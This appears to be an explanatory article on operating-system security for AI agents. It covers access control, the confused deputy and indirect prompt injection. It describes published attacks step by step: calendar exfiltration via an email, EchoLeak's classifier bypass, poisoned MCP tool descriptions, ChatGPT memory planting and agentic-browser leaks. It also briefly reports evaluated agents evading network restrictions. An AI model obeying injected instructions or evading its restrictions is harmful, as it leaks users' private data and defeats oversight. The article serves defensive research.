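# Operating system security for AI workloads: isolation between applications, model integrity and data provenance

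## What does an operating system protect, and what is different about an AI workload?

An operating system divides a computer's processor time, memory, disk and network connections among many programs, and stops each program from reading or damaging what belongs to another. Most of the methods for doing this date from the 1960s and 1970s, when people who did not trust one another began to use the same machine. Language models now run on these systems too, often as agents, which are programs in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. An agent that sorts someone's mail, edits their files and fills in their calendar works across several applications, and the operating system has to use rules designed for ordinary programs to decide what the agent may access.

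### How the system keeps programs apart

Suppose a user wants to attach a PDF of a tax return to an email. The running mail program is a process, which means a program in execution with its own memory. It cannot read the file from the disk directly because the processor runs it in "user mode", where it can add numbers and rearrange its own memory but cannot execute the privileged instructions that control memory and devices. Instead, it makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read the file. The processor then switches to "supervisor mode" and runs the kernel's code. If a program tries to execute a privileged instruction in user mode, the processor hands control to the kernel, which can terminate the program, according to *User mode, supervisor mode, and system calls*, a section of the textbook for the teaching operating system xv6.

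An operating system also protects memory. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) begins with the simplest design, in which a hardware register holds the lowest address a program may use and the length of the range above it. The hardware checks every memory reference against that range, and only the supervisor program can load the register. Current processors do the same job with page tables, which divide memory more finely. Kernel designers have to treat user code as "actively malicious", in the words of MIT's 2026 lecture notes on operating systems, and expect it to try to trick system calls into doing something they shouldn't.

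Once the request for the tax return reaches the kernel, the kernel needs a rule. Security engineers picture the rules as a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or program that makes requests) and a column for each object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell holds the permitted operations. For the mail program and two neighbours it might look like this:

| | Mailbox | Tax return | Photo folder | Network |
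|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | read, write | read | none | mail server |
| Photo editor | none | none | read, write | none |
| Backup program | read | read | read | backup server |

Real systems rarely store the whole table, since most of its cells would be empty. Access control lists store it by column, so each file has a list of who may use it and how. A capability system stores it by row and gives each program an unforgeable token for each object it may use.

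On desktop systems, the rows traditionally stood for people. A program ran with all the rights of the account that started it, so a photo editor and a mail program could both open the user's tax return. Phones restrict programs further. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel then keeps apps out of each other's data with the same checks that Linux used to separate human users. Engineers call this kind of isolated environment a sandbox.

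Under discretionary access control, a file's owner can change its permissions at will, so the owner, or any program running as the owner, can give access away. Mandatory access control removes that choice. The DoD Computer Security Center, which wrote the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted systems (the "Orange Book"), described it as a comparison between the subject's clearance and the object's classification, with labels that users cannot change at will. Such a rule might stop the mail program from sending out anything marked confidential, whatever the file's owner had permitted. Android has used both kinds. In version 5.0, SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux, kept apps separate from the system. The Android Open Source Project notes that all third-party apps shared one SELinux context at that stage, so user IDs were still the main way of separating apps from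 each other. Version 8.0 added a filter that limited which system calls an app could make.

### The confused deputy

A system can apply its rules correctly and still let the wrong thing happen. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true" account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, a special right to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

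Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its right to write in its home directory, and could not specify which one it meant to use for a given request. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone can trick into using legitimate authority they lack themselves. The compiler could not prevent this by refusing every request to write in that directory, because some were legitimate, or by keeping a list of sensitive names, because new files kept appearing. The staff added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

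With capabilities, the compiler holds one ticket for the statistics file, and the user hands it another for the debugging output. Each ticket both identifies a file and authorises its use, so a user who has no ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write there by typing its name. Hardy was not a neutral judge, since his company built a capability system, KeyKOS. Most mainstream systems still rely on access lists, but parts of the idea are in daily use. One example is the file descriptor, the number a Unix-like kernel returns when a program opens a file. According to the UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a process cannot obtain a new object by guessing a descriptor, but has to inherit one or receive it from another process. A mail program could get its attachments in a similar way, through a system file picker that gives it only the file the user clicked on.

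That arrangement also satisfies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should hold only the privileges that the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused.

### The component that does the checking

All these schemes need something to carry out the checks. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, gave that component a name, the reference monitor, and a specification. The US Air Force had commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and the threat that most concerned Anderson's panel was a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. A reference monitor checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs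 against a list of what the user behind it may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the mechanism can grant itself anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equated this with being able to prove it correct.

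Anderson applied the requirements to a system in use at the time, GCOS III on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but for input and output the program called the supervisor, most of which ran with that check switched off. This failed the requirement that the mechanism always run. The supervisor could not serve as the mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times, so it was not tamperproof.

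Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is similar to the first requirement, and they also warn about systems that remember the result of an earlier check. Unix-like systems, for example, check permission when the mail program opens the tax return, and later reads succeed even if the owner has since withdrawn permission.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. "Trusted" means that security depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. The DoD Computer Security Center used the term partly to include systems whose checking mechanism is too large or complex to meet Anderson's third requirement. Most everyday systems are in that position. The Linux kernel's source code, for example, has tens of millions of lines, though any one machine uses only part of it. The Center also observed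 that confidence falls as the base grows, and that a system can be secure only with respect to a specific policy.

### An AI workload in the system's terms

From the kernel's side, most of an AI workload consists of familiar things.

| Part | What it is | What the operating system handles |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training, which determine its behaviour | Large ordinary files |
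| Inference process | The program that loads the weights and computes the model's output | A process with a user ID |
| Accelerator memory | Working copy of the weights, with intermediate results for the text in progress | Memory on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip, which programs reach through a driver |
| Context window | The text a model works from at one time | Bytes inside a process's memory |
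| Tools | Programs the agent can use, such as mail search or a command line | Processes, system calls, network connections |
| Stored memory | Notes that last between sessions, such as the user's preferences | Ordinary files or a database |

Unlike most data files, the weight file determines what the program does. The inference program may be the same for dozens of models, so two machines can run identical code and behave differently because their weight files differ. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each fills 16 gigabytes. Many agents hold no weights and instead send the context window to a provider's model over the network. The user's own system then handles only the agent program, its passwords and keys, and an encrypted connection.

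*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a small operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the runtime (the program that runs the model in a loop) to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the context window to memory. The comparison is useful as long as one remembers that the real kernel treats the runtime as an ordinary process.

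Least privilege also has to be applied differently to AI agents. A mail program has a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's job depends on each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should have access only to that issue's page and comment box, not to the rest of the user's GitLab account, and nobody could have specified those permissions before the request.

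Christodorescu and colleagues also observe that in many agents the model has become a central part of the trusted computing base, because security depends on what the model does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends keeping the model outside the trusted computing base. Its design assumes nothing about the model's behaviour and puts the checks at the "action boundary", the interfaces through which an agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or updates its stored data.

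### One turn of an agent's loop

Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a request to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened, and save the summary to a text file. In the scheme that Pirch and colleagues derived from current open-source agents, this request runs as follows.

1. The request arrives, and the runtime checks that the sender is someone who may give the agent work.
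2. The runtime collects the earlier conversation, relevant stored memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills (a skill is a written guide to a kind of task). It combines these into a system prompt and starts a message list with that prompt and the user's request.
3. The runtime passes the list to the model and appends the model's output. Here the output is a tool call, a request that the runtime perform an action: search the mailbox for the event.
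4. The runtime runs the search tool and appends the result, including the text of the emails, to the same list. The tool reads the mailbox through a system call, as the mail program did with the tax return, and the kernel checks the rights of the process that makes the call.
5. The model receives the longer list and produces another tool call, this time to write the summary file. The cycle continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a set limit, and the runtime then sends the user a reply.

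The loop is ordinary fixed code, but the model chooses the tool calls during the task. A skill describes how to reach a goal without fixing those calls, which Pirch and colleagues note can vary with the model, the task and the rest of the context. The message list may also hold sensitive material that doesn't appear in the final reply.

By the fourth step the list contains text from whoever sent the emails. An indirect prompt injection attack places instructions in content the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes it from direct injection because a third party carries it out, often harming the model's own user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs.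 A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This requires no access to the recruiter's system, because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text as a single sequence. David C classes the attack as a confused deputy problem.

### What there is to protect

Separation between applications is the oldest of three concerns for an operating system that runs AI workloads. Data in the mail program should reach the calendar or the browser only if the user or a policy allows it, even when an agent moves the data.

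A model's weight file needs protection because anyone who can alter it can change what an agent does without touching the agent's code. File permissions control who can write to the file. The system also needs to check that the weights it has loaded are the ones the developer released, which is the purpose of model signing.

Protection can also include tracking where data has been and limiting where it may go. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but may not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975 few computer systems could do this, though some already attached labels to data for the purpose. For the agent's summary file, the system would have to record the owner and date, as for any other file, and also which emails went into it, who sent them, and where the text may go next.

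## Why do boundaries between applications fail when one AI component works across them?

Suppose an assistant on a Linux desktop is allowed to read its user's mail and calendar and open web pages. The mail and calendar programs keep their data in files in the user's home directory. The assistant runs as an ordinary process under the user's account, and its model runs on a provider's servers. The user asks for a summary of the unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to look up next week's appointments and open a certain web address with the appointments added to the end.

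If the model follows that instruction, the attack takes seven steps. In the table, `openat` opens a file, `read` copies its contents, `connect` opens a network connection, and `sendmsg` and `recvmsg` send and receive data over that connection.

| Step | What happens | System calls | Why the kernel permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads the unread mail, including the stranger's message | `openat`, `read` | The user's account may read the mail file |
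| 2 | It sends the user's request and the mail to the model | `connect`, `sendmsg` | The account may use the network |
| 3 | It receives a tool call for next week's appointments | `recvmsg` | The process opened this connection itself |
| 4 | It reads the calendar | `openat`, `read` | The user's account may read the calendar file |
| 5 | It sends the appointments to the model and receives another tool call, for the web address | `sendmsg`, `recvmsg` | The connection is still open |
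| 6 | Its browser tool connects to the attacker's server | `connect` | A browser may connect to any website |
| 7 | The browser tool requests the page, with the appointments in the address | `sendmsg` | The connection is open |

The attacker's server gets the appointments from the address it receives, so the page itself can be blank. On a phone, the assistant would also need calendar permission, but anyone who wants help with appointments will have granted it.

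The access matrix has one cell that lets the assistant read the calendar and another that lets it use the network. No cell covers sending calendar data to a particular website, so step 7 breaks no rule. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, calls this compositional risk, where a policy may permit both reading a confidential file and sending email, but doing one after the other leaks the file. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe the same pattern with a stolen credential. The agent reads the credential, packs it into an archive and uploads it to an approved server, and each step passes its own check.

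The kernel could refuse network access to any process that has read the calendar. That would prevent step 7, but also step 5, in which the assistant sends the appointments to the model it depends on. The sequence can also be legitimate. If the user had asked the assistant to find a free evening and book a table on a restaurant's website, it would have made much the same calls, including the final one to an unfamiliar server.

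An ordinary desktop mail program could often have opened the calendar file, since it ran under the same account, but it had no code to do so in response to the text of a message. Some of the separation between desktop applications has therefore come from each program's fixed purpose, which an agent lacks.

### Text from every application shares one context

When a shell script runs several programs in turn, none can read another's memory, and they exchange results through pipes or temporary files. An agent's tools may also run as separate processes, but their results all go into the same message list. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that none deliberately isolated one tool's output from the next tool's work. The processor's memory protection doesn't help because the results, such as a stranger's email and the user's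 appointments, are in the memory of one process.

The model has no internal boundary either. David C writes that a language model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as part of a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command before the visitor's text arrives, but a model has no equivalent place to fix the command.

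Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only the data it needs. In the example, one model call would summarise the stranger's email without access to the calendar or the browser, and the attack would fail. This separation is harder to use when the email proposes a meeting and the user wants to know whether they are free. Some component then has to pass the date to the call that checks the calendar, and the developer has to decide what else it may pass.

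### The agent acts with all of the user's authority

The kernel identifies the assistant by the account it runs under, so a request that began with the stranger's email has the same rights as one that began with the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that a browser agent can do much of what the user can do in a browser, so a successful injection could make it forward private email, send money or delete files in the cloud. The company advises people to use the agent logged out of their accounts where the task allows it. Errico adds that many agents have more authority than any of their tasks require, such as a calendar integration with administrator rights over a whole workspace.

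David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing, a rule taken from an online exchange between two developers. The stranger has no right to read the calendar, so the assistant would lose access to it on opening the message, and the attack would end at step 4. But the assistant also couldn't check a stranger's meeting request against the calendar, which is an ordinary part of a secretary's job.

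### The right permissions change during the task

A developer could try to give the agent only what its current task needs, but the task changes. In Christodorescu and colleagues' example, a browser agent that has commented on a GitLab issue is then asked to summarise the same issue. It now needs to be able to read the page and no longer needs the comment box. Clearing the context and working out new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If it keeps the context, the new permissions must be worked out while the context still contains text that other people wrote on the issue page.

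A task can also change without new instructions from the user. Suppose the agent finds that the issue depends on another one and reads both to give a complete summary. Most users would want that, but text on a web page has changed what the agent does, which is also how an injection works. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They compare the problem to that of programs that load new code while running. A browser usually knows the address each script came from and can restrict the script accordingly, whereas a sentence in a context window has no reliable record of its origin.

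Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, attribute the mismatch to existing security models' assumption that each user or service has known privileges and stable intentions. They propose permissions with time limits and bounds on the parameters, which for the assistant might mean "read next week's appointments, for this request only". The system still has to derive that permission from the user's words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies this as an open research problem because existing methods usually leave the translation to an unvalidated language model. What counts as "sensitive" in a policy such as "do not share sensitive data" also varies with the situation.

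### The semantic gap

Even with a perfect policy, the kernel would often lack the information to apply it, because the policy is about what the user wants and the kernel deals in files, connections and processes. Security researchers call this the semantic gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is tidying up a program's source code when it reads an instruction on a web page to insert a backdoor. A monitor inside the agent records that a tool ran a script successfully, and a system-call monitor records that a command shell wrote to a file, but neither record shows that the agent has abandoned the user's task.

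Ordinary software has the same gap but divides access control between layers. The kernel controls which files a browser may write, and the browser, which can distinguish websites, controls which site receives which cookie. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents lack such intermediate layers because the model turns a sentence directly into low-level actions.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, a proposal for a security layer above the kernel, list four cases that rules about system calls miss:

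- An agent presents valid credentials or an open file handle. The kernel accepts them without knowing who built the running code or who authorised it to act, possibly through a chain of other agents.
- A tool returns a result in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and one field contains an injected instruction. The data is well formed and violates no rule.
- An agent writes to a file that it may write to, but the content comes from an entry that an attacker planted in its stored memory.
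- An agent passes work to another agent and gives it more power than it should have. To the operating system this is a normal message between processes.

The stranger's email is an example of the JSON case, with a mail search as the tool. Zou and colleagues compare the whole problem to network firewalls that filter data packets by address and port and so cannot detect SQL injection. They offer this comparison as an intuition rather than a proof. If anything, the agent's case is harder because a user's request, unlike a database command, has no formal grammar.

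Kashyap and colleagues designed Argus to make the user's request available to the operating system's kernel. Argus copies the request as the agent sends it to the model, just before encryption. A language model then lists the files and servers that the request names and what the user wants done with them. Small programs inside the Linux kernel check the agent's operations against that list. They hold back network transmissions and changes to files outside the working directory until they are authorised. Argus also marks processes that have accessed sensitive files, and a separate language model judges cases that the fixed rules do not settle.

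On the researchers' own benchmark of 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones, Argus stopped an average of 74.1% of attacks, with rates from 61.1% to 100% across the four models that drove the agents. The agents still completed about 97% to 98% of their legitimate work. So kernel checks can stop many attacks once they have the user's request. In the calendar example, Argus would hold the connection at step 6 because the user named no website. But the researchers exclude attacks that consist entirely of authorised operations. If the user had asked the assistant to answer the stranger's email, the appointments might have gone out in the reply.

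### Is the model more like a user or a process?

Two groups of researchers have used ideas from operating systems to decide where the checks on an agent belong. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted process, which leads to different expectations.

The comparison with a user fits the attack, because people fall for phishing emails too, and a well-designed system should limit the damage when they do. The comparison also suggests useful designs, such as giving each skill its own permissions so that a weather skill cannot read private mail.

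It fails in two places. The processor's supervisor mode protects a real kernel from users, but Pirch and colleagues found that in many current agents the model's control loop, the tools and the file checks all run at the same level of trust. A malicious skill may therefore be able to replace a tool that the runtime relies on, much as if a user could rewrite the kernel's system calls. The second weakness matters more for the calendar. Discretionary access control lets users give away their own data. If the model is the user, the attack is a user sending out their own appointments, which most operating systems would allow by design.

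The process comparison works better here because kernel designers already treat processes as hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same standard to models, so its argument holds whether a model has been deceived by an attacker, makes a mistake or pursues a goal of its own. A policy can also allow a process to read data but forbid it to pass that data on, which is the rule missing from the calendar example.

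A conventional process runs a program written in advance and keeps code separate from data in memory. With data execution prevention, the operating system uses hardware support to mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Bytes arriving in an email therefore cannot run as machine instructions, even if a bug puts them in the wrong place. Pirch and colleagues describe prompt injection as an analogous but harder problem.

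One reason is that hardware can stop a processor from fetching instructions from a given region of memory, but a model has no separate instruction-fetching step to block. Every token in the context can influence the next one, and to summarise an email, the model must process its words in the same way as the user's. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside the marks. This makes attacks harder, but the defence relies on a learned tendency, and attackers have repeatedly found text that overcomes it.

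A strict ban on following instructions in data would also make agents less useful, because an agent that reads a manual to learn how to use a service is following instructions it found in data. And the ban would not stop attacks that contain no instructions, such as a false account number in an invoice, which can misdirect a payment.

Even for machine code, data execution prevention was only a partial defense, because attackers learned to chain together pieces of code already in executable memory. Engineers responded with control-flow integrity, which restricts where a running program may jump next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports no known equivalent policy for agents. Such a policy would have to specify which newly found instructions a model may act on.

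### Is this only the old confused deputy?

Kashyap and colleagues note that this problem closely resembles Hardy's confused deputy of 1988. A sceptic could say it is the same problem and that capabilities are the known remedy.

Whether the label fits depends on who counts as giving the order. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a strict definition, in which the agent reaches a resource that the user who gave the task may not reach. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database and the employee can't. The calendar attack doesn't meet this definition if the user counts as giving the order, since users may read their own calendars, but it does if the stranger counts instead.

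Hardy's compiler received the user's file name through a known route, so its programmers could have fixed the problem by attaching the user's authority to that name. The assistant, however, receives the stranger's sentence mixed in with everything else. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the traditional problem, where it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, from this one, where it is unclear what the user intended. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it. Capabilities still help reduce it. An assistant that held only a capability for the inbox could not have read the calendar, whatever the email said. But capabilities don't help when the task legitimately requires the inbox, the calendar and the web together.

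Some of these failures are the fault of applications, which supports the related objection that operating systems should stay out of the problem. Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-known techniques would mitigate many of the weaknesses they found, and some were plain programming errors. But in the calendar example, the mail program, the calendar and the browser tool all work as their developers intended. The agent's runtime is the natural place for a repair because it has both the user's request and the tool calls. It can check the command it gives to a tool, but not everything the tool does next. Zheng and colleagues note that a single shell command can have effects that a monitor inside the agent cannot detect. A check in the runtime therefore needs the kernel to confine whatever the tool starts.

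### Would a more robust model be enough?

If models reliably ignored the stranger's instruction, most of this machinery would not be needed to stop attacks by email. Models have quickly become better at resisting such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models and then used to produce training examples for GPT-5.6. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. It scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect injection, in which the attack arrives through developer tools or web pages. Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

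These rates depend on the attacker. In one set of scenarios, human testers successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 13% of cases, while GPT-Red did so in 84%. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. The 0.05% rate comes from a model trained on attacks by the same attacker, so it is weaker evidence of how well the model resists other kinds of attackers.

An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.05% and a thousand hostile emails, that is about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. In February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. At that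 rate, 20 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but the measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, the rate after 200 attempts was zero, which suggests that a model's environment can matter as much as its training.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce successful attacks but argues against relying on them alone. Even a model that no attacker could fool may misjudge what a request permits, it argues, because requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous. An explicit policy can also be checked against a specification. If developers narrow the set of permitted actions and enforce it correctly, everything they had already forbidden stays forbidden, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI also continues to use layered safeguards and monitoring alongside training.

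Enforcement outside the model works only if somebody writes the right policy and the checks cover every route. The same paper discusses an incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. Systems such as Argus also use a language model for their hardest decisions, which brings back some of the uncertainty that outside enforcement was supposed to remove. A fixed rule that lets the assistant contact only its model provider would stop the calendar theft however the stranger worded the email, but it would also block the restaurant booking unless someone had added the restaurant to the rule.

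## What have attacks across applications done in practice?

Researchers have carried out thefts much like the calendar example against ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and other widely used products. Most published cases are demonstrations by people who found a flaw, reported it to the vendor and later described it publicly. The attacks cross different boundaries, and a fix that works at one may do nothing at another.

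### Between applications

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's email and documents. It relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's data for relevant passages and adds them to the context window before the model answers. An email from an outsider can therefore end up in the same context as internal documents.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2024 attack on Copilot. The attacker sent a message containing a hidden prompt, which took effect when the user asked Copilot to summarise the message. Copilot then searched for sensitive information, encoded it in invisible characters, and put it into a harmless-looking link. The data reached the attacker only if the user clicked the link.

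A later attack, EchoLeak, needed no click, and a single email was enough to extract data from Copilot's context. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several bypasses, getting past a Microsoft classifier that looks for injected prompts and a filter that removes links. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

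The classifier and the link filter are both meant to detect attacks. Once the email had passed the classifier, it could influence what Copilot did with the company's documents, because Copilot is designed to combine email and documents. Microsoft's patch closed this route, but Copilot still has to process email from strangers.

### Between websites

A browser's same-origin policy stops a script from one website reading another site's data, but an agent built into the browser can read both sites and carry text between them. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described what this allowed in several agentic browsers.

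The browsers reused the user's cookies, including login tokens, when the agent requested a page. In one test, a document controlled by the researchers made the agent open a different site where the user was logged in, find the user's name and send it out in a web address. In another, a hostile direct message on Instagram made the agent collect contact names or pieces of other messages when the user asked for a summary. The researchers also learned a user's approximate location by having the agent search for nearby restaurants, because the search engine tailored the results to the user's location.

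One page made the agent open a login link that silently signed the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. Restricting which sites the agent could contact did little to prevent leaks, because a search query or the name lookup that precedes a connection can also carry data.

Trail of Bits did not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement in which a researcher and a vendor agree when to publish. As a short-term fix, it proposed running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This would prevent most of the thefts, but the agent would lose access to the accounts that make it convenient.

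Its long-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the agent's context. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. With no origins on the list, the agent could contact any site. With one, it could contact only that site, and with two or more it could make no requests.

Trail of Bits calls this approach flexible, but the last condition would stop an agent that had compared prices at two shops from buying anything at either. The rule also would not fully prevent the Instagram attack, because everything on Instagram comes from one origin and the agent could send the stolen text to the attacker as an Instagram message.

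### Between tools

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a tool's server sends the agent a written description of the tool. The description goes into the context window, so it can affect the model even if the agent never uses the tool.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) describes an agent connected to one server that gave it access to the user's WhatsApp account and another that offered a fact of the day. The user approved the fact-of-the-day tool based on a harmless description. The second time that tool's server started, it supplied a new description with instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history. The agent followed them without ever calling the fact-of-the-day tool.

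The agent software asked the user to confirm each message, but the confirmation box showed a phone number instead of a contact's name. The message looked like a short greeting because the stolen history was hidden past the right edge of the box. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent the theft either, because the agent had legitimate access to the decrypted messages.

Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the hostile server would not have stopped the attack, which relied only on the text of the server's description. Agent software could defend against the switch by storing the description at approval and asking the user to approve it again if it changes. Pirch and colleagues recommend something close to this, a register of tools that nobody can alter during operation. But in a second experiment, Invariant Labs obtained the user's contacts without a hostile server, by sending the user a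 WhatsApp message with injected instructions. This took more effort, possibly because developers train models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

Attackers have also exploited this boundary outside the laboratory. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' permissions, cites postmark-mcp, an MCP package whose publisher added code to steal email after 15 clean releases. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, the most popular open-source agent.

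### Between sessions

ChatGPT's memory feature stores notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how a web page or document could plant a note with instructions to include an invisible image in ChatGPT's replies, with the user's text in the image's address. When the app loaded the image, it sent the text to the attacker's server. After the user opened the hostile page just once, ChatGPT leaked every new conversation.

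OpenAI took more than a year to close the leak. Rehberger reported the image technique in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display. The check ran in the user's app instead of on OpenAI's servers, and only the web version had it. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 without the check. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that web pages could plant memories, but OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He demonstrated the full attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

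That fix blocked the leak through images, but according to Embrace The Red, a website could still plant false memories, so users had to check their stored memories themselves. The full demonstration ran on a Mac, but the image leak also affected phones. A phone's app sandbox does not prevent this kind of leak because the app is sending its own data over its own connection.

ChatGPT's memory can now draw on other programs too. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* describes an optional feature that creates memory files from what the user does in selected apps and websites. Text from one application can therefore influence work in another days later, when the user has no reason to connect the two. OpenAI says the raw records stay on the Mac in the ChatGPT app's own storage area and are deleted after 48 hours.

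### Between users: a test of four agents

Several people can share one agent, for example in an office where everybody writes to it through a chat service. Pirch and colleagues, at TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, included this situation in a study from May 2026 that ran 16 attacks against four open-source agents. They chose the most popular project on the software site GitHub from each of four categories:

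- OpenClaw, the original, has many features and can run shell commands as the user.
- IronClaw is a rewrite that makes security a priority and runs many of its tools in a sandbox.
- Nanobot is deliberately small, with a core of fewer than 6,000 lines of code.
- NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The researchers used the recommended default settings wherever possible, reasoning that most people would. But they turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, because Nanobot's documentation recommends it, so Nanobot's results are probably better than those of a typical installation.

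Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers reset to the same saved state before every test. They used eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to observe the agent and any processes and containers it started. For many attacks, this gave direct evidence of what happened, such as a write to a protected file, regardless of what the agent reported in its reply. In 11 of the tests the attacker was someone who could send the agent messages, and in five it was a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials.

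| What the attacks tested | Tests | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over commands and downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 (2 not applicable) | 3 |
| Sandboxing of the agent's code, settings and secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
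| Protection of logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 (1 not applicable) | 0 (1 not applicable) |
| **Successful attacks** | **16** | **16** | **11** | **7** | **7** |

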